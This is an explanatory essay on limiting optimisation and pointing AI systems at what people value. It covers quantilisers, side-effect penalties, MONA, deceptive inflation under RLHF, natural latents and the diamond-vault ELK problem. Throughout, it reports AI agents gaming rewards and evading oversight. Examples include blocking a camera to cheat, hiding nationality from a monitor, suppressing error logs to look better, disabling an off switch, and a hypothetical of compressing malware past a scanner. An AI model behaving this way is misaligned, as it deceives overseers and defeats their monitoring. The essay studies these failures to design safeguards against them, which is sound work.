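In Gans's example, the starting model gives the overrated answer C only once in fifty draws, and this rarity is a reason to doubt C's score. People have mostly rated the kinds of answer a starting model often gives, so scores are usually more reliable for common answers than for rare ones. Developers could therefore keep the score they have and limit how far optimisation moves the model from its starting behaviour. Weak optimisation of a poor objective can be both safe and useful, so some intermediate level may capture most of the real improvements and few of the score's mistakes.

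### Choosing at random from the best options

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by score and picks at random from the best fraction q. The base distribution might give the probability that a person would take each action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises its score.

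An AI that has to shorten a hospital's waiting list could generate 1,000 plans of the kind a hospital manager might propose, predict the length of the list under each, and pick one of the best 100 at random. Such an AI is a quantiliser with q = 0.1. If one of the 1,000 plans shortens the list by deleting patients' records, that plan probably ranks first. If it does, a maximiser would always choose it, while the quantiliser would choose it 1 per cent of the time.

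That is ten times as often as the manager would choose it, and the increase can never be larger than ten. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The best fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantiliser divides by q to make the probabilities sum to one. An action inside the best fraction gets D(a)/q, an action outside it gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let h(a) be the harm that an action does and the score overlooks, where h(a) is never negative. Then

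E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · h(a) / q = E_D[h] / q

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a person would cause a disaster in one decision out of a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause it in at most one out of ten thousand. The bound holds even if nobody can recognise the disaster or has thought of it, so it also covers outcomes in the scoring gap.

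Taylor proved that no other method gives a better guarantee, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the argument. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among the methods that stay within this limit, the quantiliser achieves the highest score, because it raises the probability of the highest-scoring actions to the limit before it uses any others.

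Carey also warns against a simpler approach, in which an agent adds a bonus for familiar actions to its score and then takes the action with the highest total. When there are very many actions, each one has a tiny probability under the base distribution. Always taking one of them raises its probability enormously, and the possible harm has no upper limit.

### The three answers under a limit

In Gans's example, the proxy score ranks C first, then A, then B. The best half of the base distribution consists of all of C's probability, 0.02, and 0.48 of A's 0.49. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 doubles these figures, so it gives C 4 per cent of the time and A 96 per cent. Its average true value is 0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.88. Other values of q give:

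| q | Probability of C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimisation) | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.576 | 0.791 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.628 | 0.700 |
| 0.02 or less | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As β shrinks, true value under a KL penalty also rises and then falls, with a peak of 0.86. The quantiliser's peak is slightly higher because it can drop B completely while only doubling the probability of C. At β = 0.1, the penalised model gives C about as often as the quantiliser, but it still gives B 19 per cent of the time. A smaller β would remove B but also make C more likely.

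Quantilisers and KL penalties both only change how often the system gives answers that the starting model could already give. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes this point about the KL penalty. However, a quantiliser limits how much more likely each answer can become, while a KL penalty depends on an average over all answers. Under a KL penalty, a rare answer can therefore become many times more likely while adding little to the penalty, and the penalty can fail altogether if the score is sometimes enormously wrong.

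The table suggests choosing a moderate limit, but developers cannot see its last column. They could stop when further optimisation hardly raises the proxy score. That would work here, because moving from q = 0.5 to q = 0.1 raises the score by only 0.003 and lowers true value by 0.08. It would not work if the score overrated C by much more, because the rise in score would then look like a large improvement.

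The bound on harm gives little guidance when harm is common. If harm means an unacceptable answer, the base distribution's expected harm is 0.257, and the bound for q = 0.5 is 0.514, while the actual figure is 0.12. For any q below 0.257, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information. The bound is useful for rare disasters, where the probability is still small after dividing by q. Developers could then set q to the risk a person would pose divided by the risk the developers are willing to accept.

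To do this, they need to know both risks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate them. It also warns that turning such a dial seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

An experiment with robots shows that a limit on optimisation can also be too strict. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model that controls a robot proposes 75 candidate actions, and a selection rule spreads its choice over several of the best-scoring ones. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of the gain.

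### What the guarantee leaves out

A quantiliser inherits the dangers of its base distribution. If hospital managers often falsify records, a quantiliser that copies them may do so up to 1/q times as often. Developers also have only a sample of human behaviour and must train a model to imitate it. The bound then applies to the model's distribution, so if the model takes a dangerous action more often than people do, the quantiliser may take it up to 1/q times as often as the model.

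The proof also assumes that any effects the score leaves out are harmful. Suppose a caretaker spends half of each day on inspections, which prevent £100 of damage an hour, and half on quick repairs, which cause £100 of damage an hour. The score measures neither effect, and on average they cancel out. If quick repairs score higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 that uses the caretaker's behaviour as its base distribution does only quick repairs and causes £100 of damage an hour. Carey proves that when unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

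Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games, using recordings of human players as the base distribution and a deliberately flawed score. In one game, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning forwards, and a fully optimised robot leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilisers outperformed full optimisation in all three games. But only the quantiliser for the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation, and in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The results suggest that quantilisers protect against extreme behaviour, but it's less clear that they improve on copying people.

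Repeated decisions weaken the protection further. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The person it imitates, whose chance per decision is one in a million, would have a 1 per cent chance over the same number of decisions.

The increase can also multiply when a disaster requires several steps. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 can double the probability of each step, so it can make a particular series of 20 steps about a million times more likely. If a person would take those steps once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser could take them once in a thousand. An agent could instead choose among complete 20-step plans with the same q, which would keep the increase to a factor of two, but it would then usually be only slightly better than a person. If the steps are independent, only about one plan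 in a million is in the better half at every step, so choosing only such plans again requires a q of about one in a million.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a case that avoids this problem. An agent explores every state it can reach, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. If 50 states report a high reward and one of them has a faulty sensor, the agent has a 2 per cent chance of settling in the faulty one. It chooses only once, so the risk doesn't multiply. This works only if the agent can explore safely and stay where it is, which is rarely possible outside a simple model.

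An agent might also hand its task to another agent, and one that wants only a good enough result could build a maximiser to get it. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will rarely do this if people rarely would. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers. If a person would delegate to a maximiser once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may do so once in 100, and the limit on optimisation would no longer apply after that.

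### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with short plans?

It isn't obvious that choosing at random makes an agent safer. Suppose a computer uses a fixed random-number generator to list strategies from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, about one strategy in a hundred is among the best 1 per cent, so the first few hundred will almost certainly include one. A maximiser could specify that strategy by its position on the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) binary digits (seven in this case), plus a fixed number for the instruction to consult the list. A maximiser limited to strategies with short descriptions can therefore score about as well as a quantiliser.

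The reverse also holds if the base distribution consists of randomly generated computer programs. Each extra binary digit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so the best program of n digits appears roughly once in 2ⁿ draws. A quantiliser with a q of roughly 1/2ⁿ would choose that program or one that scores at least as well. Apart from the fixed number of extra digits, the two agents then achieve equivalent scores.

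This would be a problem for quantilisers, because a short plan can be very dangerous. For example, an instruction to write and run a program that maximises the score fits in a few lines. Researchers have also long considered restricting an AI's output, and a quantiliser would add little to that idea.

But the argument compares only scores, not harm. The restricted maximiser always picks its highest-scoring strategy, while a quantiliser picks any given strategy with a limited probability. People's actions are also very different from random programs. Deleting the hospital's records has a short description, but managers almost never do it. The argument does not refute Taylor's bound, but it shows that the protection comes from a base distribution in which harmful actions are rare. Without that, picking at random from the best options provides little safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers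 Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses power-seeking in decision rules that include quantilisers with a uniform base distribution, where every option is equally likely.

### Aiming for a target level

Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues give an agent a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. For example, a charity might ask the agent to raise about £10,000. If a raffle would bring in £6,000 on average and a dinner £14,000, the agent could choose each half the time to average £10,000.

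*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) explains how this works over many steps with a single measure. The agent calculates the lowest and highest totals it could expect from its current position, and the user's target is a range between them. It then calculates the same two limits for each available action and shifts the target range to fit between them, narrowing it if necessary. Each action gets its own target, and the agent can mix actions so that the expected total stays within the user's range.

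The target is an average because an agent that had to ensure it raised at least £10,000 would still be a maximiser. It could always do more to increase its probability of success. An agent that aims for an average of £10,000 has no reason to secure a second venue in case the first burns down.

But many policies can meet the same target, and some may be harmful. An agent in Gans's example that aims for an average proxy score of 0.60 could give A 86 per cent of the time and B the rest, for an average true value of 0.86. It could also give C 75 per cent of the time and B the rest, for an average true value of 0.45. Both mixtures meet the target exactly, so the agent needs another criterion for choosing the better one.

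Users can set targets for several measures at once, which would help if one of them distinguished A from C, but they would still have to know what to measure. With a single measure, changing how the agent sets its later targets makes it behave like a quantiliser, which would restore the protection of a base distribution.

### Penalties for side effects

Another way to limit an AI is to charge it for changing the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which measures change by its effect on what the agent could still achieve. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Vᵢ(a) be how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximises

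r̂(a) − λ · Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(∅)| / Σ Vᵢ(∅)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the shortest route to a target pushes a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out. There are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and one of them requires moving the crate. The push reduces that value to zero, so the penalty is 10/30 of λ. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, this costs 0.22 points. Walking round the crate takes two extra steps, which cost less than 0.01 at the paper's discount rate, so the robot walks round.

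Turner and colleagues expect this to protect the true objective even if nobody has written it down, because a broken machine or an injured worker makes many goals harder to achieve. In their simulated grids, the full method avoided the side effect in all five tests. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough for the method to work.

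Small changes to the formula produced strange behaviour. One version penalised only losses of ability, and the agent disabled the off switch, because staying on does not reduce what an agent can achieve. Another version compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed. When a third version compared everything with the starting state, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. The full method avoids these failures by penalising gains in ability as well as losses, and by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

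Stuart Armstrong argues that no purely abstract formula can define low impact. Every action has irreversible effects, if only on the movement of the air, so somebody has to decide which effects count. Armstrong imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them switch on a green, red or blue light, and its designers can't remember whether the fourth starts a nuclear war or switches on a yellow light. Most people would call the AI low-impact only if the fourth output is the yellow light. But under a goal that ranks yellow lights as the worst possible outcome, war would be the low-impact result. Armstrong accepts that this goal is ridiculous, but he thinks designers have to say which goals are reasonable, and that requires some knowledge of human values.

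The success of random goals may be weaker evidence against this than it seems, because the grids contained only things like crates, vases, people and switches. Their designers had already left out irrelevant details such as air currents. A random goal in such a world is therefore likely to involve something people care about, which may not be true in a more detailed world. However, Armstrong thinks that choosing the relevant effects is easier than specifying everything people value, because people who disagree about morality mostly agree about what counts as needless damage.

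Setting λ is also difficult. In the experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never completed a task that ended when it reached its goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents and adjust λ during use. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each proposed action, and the penalty measures how far their scores differ from those for a cautious default action. λ rises after a harmful result and falls after a safe one. Overman and Bayati prove that this holds the long-run rate of harm to a chosen target. The method requires somebody to notice the harm afterwards, so it can't control harms that stay hidden or happen only once.

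### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

AI systems increasingly learn from long series of actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that follows from it. This can teach a system to set up a trick that pays off many steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit optimisation to a single step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

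immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be, and it must not depend on what actually happens next. An agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only the steps that look useful to the overseer.

Suppose an agent that earns money online discovers that it can send malicious software by email. The developers scan all outgoing code and penalise anything suspicious. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profit rewards the compression. With MONA, the agent gains nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer thinks compression is useful. The overseer doesn't have to know that compression can hide malicious software.

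Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, using the same rewards at each step for ordinary training and MONA. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

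The second task was to assess loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote the application and then decided from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, whereas the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

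The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary model still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

In the third setting, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in to collect two rewards. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. When the overseer's estimates were very inaccurate, the agent had to plan a few steps ahead to succeed, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did the task without cheating.

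How the overseer forms its approval matters a great deal. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that tone. If the overseer instead waits for the real outcome before approving, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

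MONA also doesn't prevent an AI from fooling the overseer with a single action. In one step, an AI can flatter the overseer or write code that contains the expected answers to the tests. A rater who wrongly believes the dam's gates will open would still approve a report that relies on them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but they acknowledge that this may severely restrict a very capable system.

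The drawback is that an agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised expert players, so an overseer would have had little reason to approve it. Ruling out such moves in Go would bring no benefit, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy that people don't understand may be very good or may exploit an error in the reward, and they often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak for the protection to outweigh its drawbacks.

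In practice, a trained model would probably have to supply much of the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the camera setting:

| Training method | Blocked the camera to cheat | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

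The agent with learned approval didn't cheat, but it usually failed to do the task. Heath trained it for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have made the agent more useful, but it might also have taught it to cheat, since an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block the camera first.

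## Point at what people care about, not at their ratings

MONA rewards actions that look good to an overseer, and RLHF rewards replies that look good to a rater. But people usually want things to be good, not just to look good. A mother who hopes her son abroad is healthy would not be satisfied by convincing forged letters. On this view, an objective should refer to the son's health itself and treat the mother's ratings only as evidence about it. However, it is hard to explain to a computer what "the son's health itself" is.

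John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2020 in *The Pointers Problem*, a name he borrowed from Demski. In his opening example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. One world has a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures probably don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. A few pictures from other worlds show mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want mass graves kept out of the news.

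### Values that depend on things nobody observes

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner whose picture of the world consists of variables X and the causal links between them. The person chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(a)]

where u is how much the person values a state of the world, and do(a) means that the person brings a about. Some of the variables are observations, such as the light that reaches the person's eyes. Most are *latent variables*, which the picture contains but the person doesn't observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. What people value depends almost entirely on latent variables, and even a perfect reasoner could not work out all of their values from the observations. The person therefore only ever has an estimate of u.

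People never think about many of these variables. Suppose someone values u, the total happiness of eight billion people, and faces a decision that affects only one neighbour. They can choose correctly by considering only the neighbour, because everyone else's happiness is the same under every option. This explains how people can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet. It also means we may be unable to infer from their choices how much they value it, so even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves some values undetermined.

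The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. It could then no longer gain by choosing which pictures to show. But the person would have to predict what each action would do, which may take more thought than anyone can manage, and their understanding of the world may be wrong. Some actions may also involve concepts the person doesn't have. For example, a medieval farmer could not sensibly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

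Wentworth argues that we can't always fix this by combining the person's values with the AI's more accurate picture of the world, because those values may depend on things that don't exist. For example, some people want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI that uses these people's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but its own picture contains no ghosts, so the person's utility function u would be missing an input.

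For someone who occasionally lights incense, it is reasonable to answer that if there are no ghosts, there is nothing to do for them. Demski describes a harder case, in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by saying that these make their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually settle on new values, but they might not trust in advance that those values would be good. Demski's more ordinary example is depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. An AI that modelled every symptom accurately might have no variable for depression, but patients would still want it to cure their depression.

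### A user who sees only the log

The installation example from Lang and colleagues shows what happens when training doesn't distinguish an outcome from the evidence for it. An assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts 1 more point. The user sees only a log. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failed second installation.

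The table shows the average value of each choice and the value it appears to have to the user. In the first case, the installation works half the time, and a user who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure. In the second, it works 10 per cent of the time, and the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 90 per cent.

| Assistant's choice | First case: true value | First case: apparent value | Second case: true value | Second case: apparent value |
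|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, a hidden failure is really worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. The user sees a log that shows only the driver and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it hides a failure, so they value it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. This is better than the −4 of an open failure, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors unless the user thinks a hidden failure is more than 83 per cent likely. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the assistant looks better than it would under the best policy and the user overestimates it more.

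In the second case the assistant should stop, because the installation will probably fail. But a suspicious user values the resulting log at only −4.4, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation openly, which loses 3.5 points of true value but avoids the suspicion. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

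They prove that, if events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. Telling users to be more suspicious is therefore not a general solution, because suspicion would stop the deception in the first case but causes the mistake in the second.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

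A system that knew how suspicious the user was could try to correct for this. Lang and colleagues gave a learner this information and tested it on both cases. In the second case the learner correctly stopped after installing the driver, but in the first it still hid errors.

This is because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages. The user's feedback therefore shows only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the user thinks they are equally likely, the feedback fits a value of 11 for each, but it fits equally well if a success without suppressed messages is worth 1 and a success with them is worth 21. If those are the true values, hiding errors is the right policy. The second case had the same ambiguity, so Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

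In general, let G be the list of true values for every possible course of events, and let B be a table of how likely the evaluator considers each course of events after each observation. The feedback depends only on the product B·G. If B·G′ = 0 for some nonzero list G′, then G and G + G′ lead to the same feedback, so no amount of feedback can distinguish them. In the example, G′ subtracts 10 from the value of one kind of success and adds 10 to the other.

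Real people don't assign probabilities to everything that might have happened inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of features that the evaluator thinks are present. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a robot hand and thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that modeled this belief could attribute their ratings to grasping.

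As in inverse reward design, the value of a piece of work is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose an evaluator gives working code 3 points and a security flaw −10. She misses the flaw in one program and gives it 3. If she never notices a flaw, her ratings are the same whatever weight she gives to flaws, and a learner could even conclude that she likes them. But if she notices a flaw in just one other working program, she gives that program −7. A learner that knows she missed the first flaw can then work out the weight of −10 and correct the first rating from 3 to −7. Lang and Forré prove that such a correction is always possible if adding and scaling the feature lists the evaluator has in mind can produce every feature list that can occur.

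This could correct the rater who wrongly believes that the dam's spillway gates will open. It would need another report in which the rater noticed a gate failure and marked it down, and a system that represents both what the gates will do and what the rater thinks they will do. Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large pretrained model for this. Its features needn't match the rater's, as long as a linear formula converts one set into the other, both for what happened and for what the rater believes happened. They present this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it.

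### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Such a conversion may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one can be guaranteed. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, Λ. This is guaranteed exactly when Λ satisfies two conditions:

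P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, means that Λ accounts for everything that connects the two parts. The second, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. A variable that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container is an approximate example. You can work out the temperature from a small sample taken anywhere in the container, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one sample teaches you almost nothing more about those in another.

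Wentworth and Lorell's proof assumes that Bob's variable also accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Alice can recover Λ from either part, so the parts have Λ in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. If Λ can be recovered from whichever variable he uses, it must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

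The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. She can nearly always tell the majority in one batch from the other, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

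Wentworth and Lorell think that many concepts do translate in practice. Small children learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word could refer to. Neural networks trained separately also develop similar internal representations. But most of these networks learn from text and pictures that people made, so the similarity may come partly from the data.

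It's also unclear whether the theory covers the concepts that matter most for human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that work on natural latents mostly uses examples like gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discusses friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes testing a wider list, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubts that even "chair" would pass, because what chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them. Another notes that people who put out ant traps deceive the ants, but few would call them dishonest, perhaps because nobody regards ants as partners in communication. An AI far more intelligent than people might apply the same concept of honesty and not consider it dishonest to deceive them.

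Happiness may fail the redundancy condition. A face or a voice often reveals whether someone is happy, but people can smile through grief, and then neither is enough to tell. An AI might still learn a similar concept, but the theorem would guarantee only a rough translation between its concept and ours, and strong optimisation could exploit the difference.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if an AI has a concept that matches a person's, someone still has to get the AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about this problem.

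A vault contains a diamond and a camera. An AI called the predictor works out what the camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but the video it outputs shows the diamond in place. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

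People can supply correct answers for simple cases, but two very different reporters would both learn to give those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor knows. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
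| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty vault | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

If training includes only cases like the first two, both reporters get full marks. Adding cases like the third makes things worse if the people providing the answers are fooled, because training then penalises the direct translator.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference using two networks of linked variables, one in the predictor and one in the person. The direct translator converts the state of the predictor's network into the corresponding state of the person's. The human simulator converts only the observations, then infers the rest as the person would. Both methods produce a complete and sensible set of answers, so searching for any mapping that works may well find the wrong one.

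Scalable oversight would help people detect more thefts. But a human simulator could learn to predict what people with that help would believe, and it would still be wrong about any theft they missed. *Prizes for ELK proposals* argues that such cases are likely to remain, because training can give a model kinds of understanding that people could not reach through ordinary science with similar computing power.

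ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward a reporter whose answers depend on what is really happening. If the video looks the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while a direct translator can give different ones. Rewarding different answers would not be enough on its own, because a reporter could change its wording and still say "safe" both times. Researchers have also tried to read knowledge directly from models' internal activity.

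### Extending a concept beyond its examples

Armstrong's approach, concept extrapolation, deals with cases where an old concept could extend to a new situation in several ways. In the simple training cases, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" were always true together. A system that extrapolates well would learn both concepts, detect that a hacked camera can show a diamond that isn't in the vault, and determine which concept people meant.

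People can answer that question easily, even though they could not have said whether the diamond was still there. The main attraction of the approach is that people only have to say what they want, and the AI works out the facts. It works only if the AI comes up with the right alternatives. If the AI can distinguish only between two camera angles, asking people which they prefer won't protect the diamond.

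Sometimes people have no answer ready, as with the 1985 will and the online account. Extrapolation can show the family that they have a choice to make, but there may be no existing preference to discover.

Armstrong has also suggested that there are no indescribable hellworlds, meaning that any terrible world has some flaw that somebody could explain to people, who would then reject that world. If so, an opponent in a debate could in principle always point out what is wrong with a plan. Demski doubts this, because people with enough time to reflect might object to features of a world that no such debate could establish.

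### Whose beliefs the AI should use

Most proposals for learning values combine a person's values with the AI's beliefs. Demski argued against this in *Policy Alignment* (2018). In his view, what people want from a helper is that it does what they would prefer it to do, given both their values and their beliefs. The AI should then choose the action a that maximises

Σ P_H(s | a) · U_H(s)

where the sum covers every possible state of the world s, P_H is the person's probability for that state if the AI takes the action, and U_H is how much the person values it.

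Suppose the AI in charge of the dam thinks that raising the water has a 99 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the residents and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −100. The plan is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 by the AI's beliefs. The residents think the chance of a disaster is 30 per cent, so the plan is worth 7 − 30 = −23 by their beliefs. If there is no time to investigate, an AI that uses the residents' values and its own beliefs raises the water, while Demski's AI does not.

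Demski also points out that a person's choices don't reveal which part of their motivation is belief and which is value. Someone who ignores the possibility that love isn't real may think it very unlikely, or may not care what happens in a world without love. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. An AI that follows the combination of beliefs and values doesn't have to separate them.

A reader objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would disapprove. Demski replied that an owner who trusts the AI's knowledge of lotteries will approve of a policy of buying such tickets. An owner who has good reason to distrust it should not want the AI to spend the money.

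Demski wants the AI to use the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, including beliefs about who knows better, so it doesn't have to share people's mistakes. Someone might trust an outstanding psychiatrist more than themselves to judge how depressed they are. Similarly, people could decide that an AI's model tracks something they care about better than their own does, and the AI could then rely on that model.

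The vault example shows why it is hard to decide when to give an AI that trust. People would probably judge the AI by its record on questions they could check, but a human simulator would have a perfect record there, because it goes wrong only where people do. So the residents could not rely on a good record to decide whether to believe the AI about the dam.

Wentworth accepts that a fully satisfactory solution would need to reflect how people want to handle such conflicts. He still thinks there is probably a general way to match concepts between models. It would sometimes fail, as with the concept of ghosts, but he expects it could report the failure instead of returning a wrong match.

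### Rewards that nobody can perceive

In the discussion below *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy adds that a person is still learning about the world, so it is a mistake to treat their picture of it as fixed. In her formal model, the person starts with a coarse model, which has a set of states and a reward r for each one. The coarse model leaves open exactly how one state leads to the next, so many detailed theories are compatible with it. Each theory comes with a map ι that takes its detailed states s to the coarse ones. The reward under that theory is

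r(ι(s))

For example, the coarse model might contain the state "my neighbour is happy". A medieval theory explains this by the balance of fluids in the body and a modern one by activity in the brain, but each has a map that specifies which of its states count as happiness. The person can therefore change theories and keep valuing the same thing, without observing the reward.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should start from the user's beliefs as well as the user's values. She argues that it could still do better than the user because it has other ways to observe and act. These include access to a computer, which lets it consider theories the user could not work through.

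The coarse model never changes. If it contains ghosts, every later theory needs a rule for which of its states count as happy ghosts. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when two theories predict the same observations but different rewards, as happens in the vault.

### Finding a concept and caring about it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thinks Wentworth's problem combines two separate ones. An advanced AI will probably understand ordinary English sentences, so people can identify a concept by describing it to the AI. Getting the AI to care about the concept is a different task. Ngo imagines a long conversation with an alien about human happiness. By the end, the two agree completely on what happiness is, but the alien still has no interest in making people happy.

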